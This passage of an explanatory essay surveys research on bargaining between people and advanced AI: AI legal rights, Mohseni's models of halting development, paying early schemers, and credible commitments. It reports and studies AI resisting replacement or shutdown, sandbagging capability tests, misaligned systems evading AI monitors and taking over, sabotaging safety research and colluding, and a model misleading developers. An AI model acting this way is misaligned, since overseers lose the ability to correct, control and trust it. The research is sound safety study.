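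Thompson similarly thinks that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. It might still harm people by accident, for instance through pollution, and he suggests that they could pay it to stop. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But they would need something it wanted, and it might want only the land and energy they need to live.

Barnett recognises that wild animals are a less comforting comparison. People often kill them without hostility, by clearing forests and building roads. He gives three reasons to expect AI systems to treat people better than that. Unlike animals, people can negotiate and keep agreements. AI systems might adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since each system could one day be weaker than a newer one. People might also enhance their own abilities and keep up. However, AI systems could get the same insurance from a norm that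 protected only other AI systems.

One critic replied to Barnett that a negotiated settlement with a much stronger AI could amount to extortion. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic in return for a large payment, and then demand another payment five minutes later. As fighting became easier for the AI and people had less to offer, the terms would get worse. In the end, the AI might offer people a painless death if they didn't resist, which both sides would still prefer to a war. Barnett thinks that even then AI would create enough wealth to leave people better off than before, perhaps with a comfortable retirement, though he admits he hasn't fully defended this.

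Mohseni's model shows that Barnett's argument depends on the AI being able to get everything it wants without touching what people have. In that case, people lose nothing when bargaining fails, and they keep their old standard of living whether or not the AI cares about them. But if the AI outbids them for land and energy, they can lose a great deal without any violence. Barnett may well be right about an AI with modest goals. An AI with insatiable goals, however, wants people's resources even though it has no use for the people, and the comparison with hunter-gatherers fails. In many places, farmers and settlers took hunter-gatherers' land without needing anything else from them.

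People may also want more than comfort, such as the ability to correct the AI. In that case, some alignment is necessary even when the AI's goals are modest, because correction can interfere with any goal. Mohseni finds that more effective oversight requires more alignment, because the AI has more to lose by accepting it.

### Stopping in time

People might try to stop AI development before they lose their leverage. Mohseni divides the transition into two periods. After the first, people can halt development and keep their current terms, or let the AI grow and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them. Halting can waste a large gain, because the later economy might have produced enough to make both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI would prevent this, as it would in the case of Fearon's growing country. Such a promise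 is easiest to arrange while people can still halt development, since a more capable AI might outwit whoever is supposed to enforce it.

A moderately aligned AI can make the problem worse. In one example, Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power, and counted how often people would halt when both sides could have done better by continuing. People halted in 65 percent of cases when alignment was 0, 86 percent when it was 0.8, 43 percent when it was 0.99, and none when it was 0.998 or more. An AI that cares about people gives them very good terms in the first period, so they have more to lose by going on.

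They also need to know when to halt. Suppose people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that continuing is worth 100 to the AI. It can hide its capability by deliberately doing badly on tests, but the testers catch this 80 percent of the time. Hiding gives it a 20 percent chance of continuing, which is worth 20 on average, so it hides if it gives up less than 20 by doing so. Mohseni proves that if highly capable systems aren't too common, all of them hide, including the aligned ones. Catching an AI hiding its capability therefore wouldn't show that it was misaligned. He advises against making the decision to halt depend on capability alone, because that gives every capable system a reason to hide.

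This result assumes a narrow definition of alignment. The aligned AI in the model cares about human welfare and wants to keep running, but it doesn't mind deceiving people. A system that also valued honesty, or was content to be halted when people chose, might show what it could do.

Even if developers build a well-aligned AI, less aligned versions might replace it. Suppose each aligned system leaves 20 percent of its resources to people, while a misaligned one keeps everything, and systems that keep more grow faster. Monitors catch misaligned systems 30 percent of the time and confiscate half their resources. The average loss is then 15 percent, which is less than the 20 percent aligned systems give away, so the misaligned ones spread. If monitors caught them 80 percent of the time, the average loss would be 40 percent and the misaligned systems would die out. But if the monitors are AI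 systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread. In this example, once more than half of the systems were misaligned, they would take over. Monitors from outside the population would avoid that tipping point.

### Giving AI systems legal rights

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib want to use the law to create a lasting interest in trade. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that present law puts people and human-level AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. AI systems are property, and if an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, the owner would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI can't pursue its goals once it is replaced, so it resists, and people then try harder to shut it down. Each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace.

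Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either. People couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems became more capable, and such a right helps the AI only by making its owner worse off.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. A contract to keep the peace would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a suit. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading computing power for the cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more gives them a reason not to fight.

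Suppose an AI could gain 10 from a successful attack. Trade with people is worth 1 a year to it, and it values each year at 95 percent of the one before. All future trade is then worth 20, so the AI does not attack. If people become less useful and trade is worth only 0.4 a year, the total falls to 8, so it attacks.

So the proposal works only as long as people have enough to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many others do, because people may remain better than AI at some valuable tasks and, even after losing that lead, keep a comparative advantage in others. They set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Mohseni objects that people would most need protection from such systems. A law that still bound the AI would need an enforcer. That could be another AI, in which case people would depend on how much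 the enforcer cared about them. It could also be a constraint inside the AI itself, which would be a form of alignment.

Barnett supports similar rights, partly because an AI that can pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive people about them. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted to make paperclips would do better to buy and sell them than to risk prison or deactivation. His critic doubts that this would end the deception. An AI that may own property can make more paperclips, but it might make even more if it also got away with starting a pandemic. Legal rights change how much an AI stands to gain from honest trade, but whatever the law forbids, some AIs will gain by doing it secretly, and the law would still have to deter them.

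### Paying an AI that can't win

Some researchers propose making deals earlier, with AI systems that secretly oppose their developers but aren't strong enough to defeat them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes such a system with less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The system expects its developers to replace it with a more capable model. That model might take over, but it probably wouldn't share its predecessor's goals, and the two can't agree on terms in advance because the new model doesn't exist yet.

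Such an AI could help people by revealing that it is misaligned, stopping its sabotage of safety research, pointing out security flaws, or explaining the signals its copies use to collude. In return, people would promise it money or computing power to spend on its own goals, as long as this did no harm.

Suppose that without a deal, an early AI has a 1 percent chance of controlling the future, a later AI has 29 percent, and people have 70 percent. With the early AI's help, people could raise their chance to 90 percent and cut the later AI's to 10 percent. If people promise the early AI 5 percent of all resources should they stay in control, they can expect 85.5 percent of resources on average instead of 70 percent, and the early AI can expect 4.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The same offer wouldn't interest an AI with a 60 percent chance of taking everything, unless it cared much more about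 having some resources than about having more. The best time to offer a deal is therefore before the AI becomes dangerous. If AI progress is very fast, developers might go from having a system they can fully control to having one they have no hope of winning over with a deal within a few months.

One objection to the idea, raised in the discussion of a related proposal, is that people are likely to lose if they bargain with systems that are very good at manipulation. If bargaining became normal, individual researchers might also start making promises on their own. And a private company has no authority to give away part of humanity's future, so it might have to offer smaller payments that it can make itself.

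### Why promises are hard in both directions

An AI has good reason to doubt that people will keep their side of a deal. It can't sue them, and it usually forgets a negotiation when the conversation ends, while they remember what it said. An AI that admits to being misaligned also gives its developers a reason to retrain it or withhold it from use. Researchers often put AI systems in invented situations to see how they behave, so a real offer can look like another test.

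Redwood Research suggests setting up a foundation whose trustees would hold the payment and represent the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust the trustees rather than the company. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that the company sign contracts with several people the AI trusts. If the AI keeps its side of the deal, the company owes these people the money, and they can sue if it doesn't pay. They also promise the AI to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce their promise to the AI, and Nardo has come to think that most of the credibility would come from the habits of particular people. One reader pointed out that a company could invent the arrangement and show the AI forged contracts. Nardo had no clever solution, but thought the deception would be harder if the AI had internet access while it worked and could, for example,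 talk to one of these people by video.

If an AI doubts that people will pay what they promise, they can make up for some of that doubt by offering more. If the AI thinks there is a 20 percent chance they will pay, they have to offer five times as much as they would if it trusted them completely. But an offer that is too generous is hard to believe. Paying immediately for results that people can check immediately avoids much of the problem and builds a record of kept promises.

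Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment of this kind by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They tested Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that sometimes misled its developers to avoid tasks it objected to. They offered it the chance to object openly, with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and they donated the money. But offering money worked no better than simply offering to take its objection to Fish, who works on AI model welfare. This is encouraging evidence that a model will respond to a genuine offer, but it only weakly suggests that payment is the reason.

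Rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If developers paid an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, it might scheme to have evidence to sell. Transformer also reports a proposal for companies to mark genuine statements with a tag they never use when lying. The tag would be valuable only if companies didn't use it to make their tests more convincing, and some useful tests depend on deception. As developers get better at deceiving an AI, it becomes harder for them to convince it that a true promise is true.

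People have their own reasons to doubt the AI. They can check a security flaw or a demonstration of hidden reasoning on the spot, but they can't easily check whether the AI has stopped sabotaging research or given them its best ideas. It is also unclear who is bound by the deal, since one copy of a model may accept an offer that another copy has no record of. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents that describe the agreement, so that every copy has that information.

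Redwood Research proposes holding back most of the payment for promises that nobody can check yet. Developers would keep records of what the AI did, and investigators with better tools would later examine them and decide what it had earned. The AI would then have an interest in people staying in control, because only they would pay it. The plan requires an AI patient enough to wait, and it stops working if the AI becomes strong enough to take more than people have promised.
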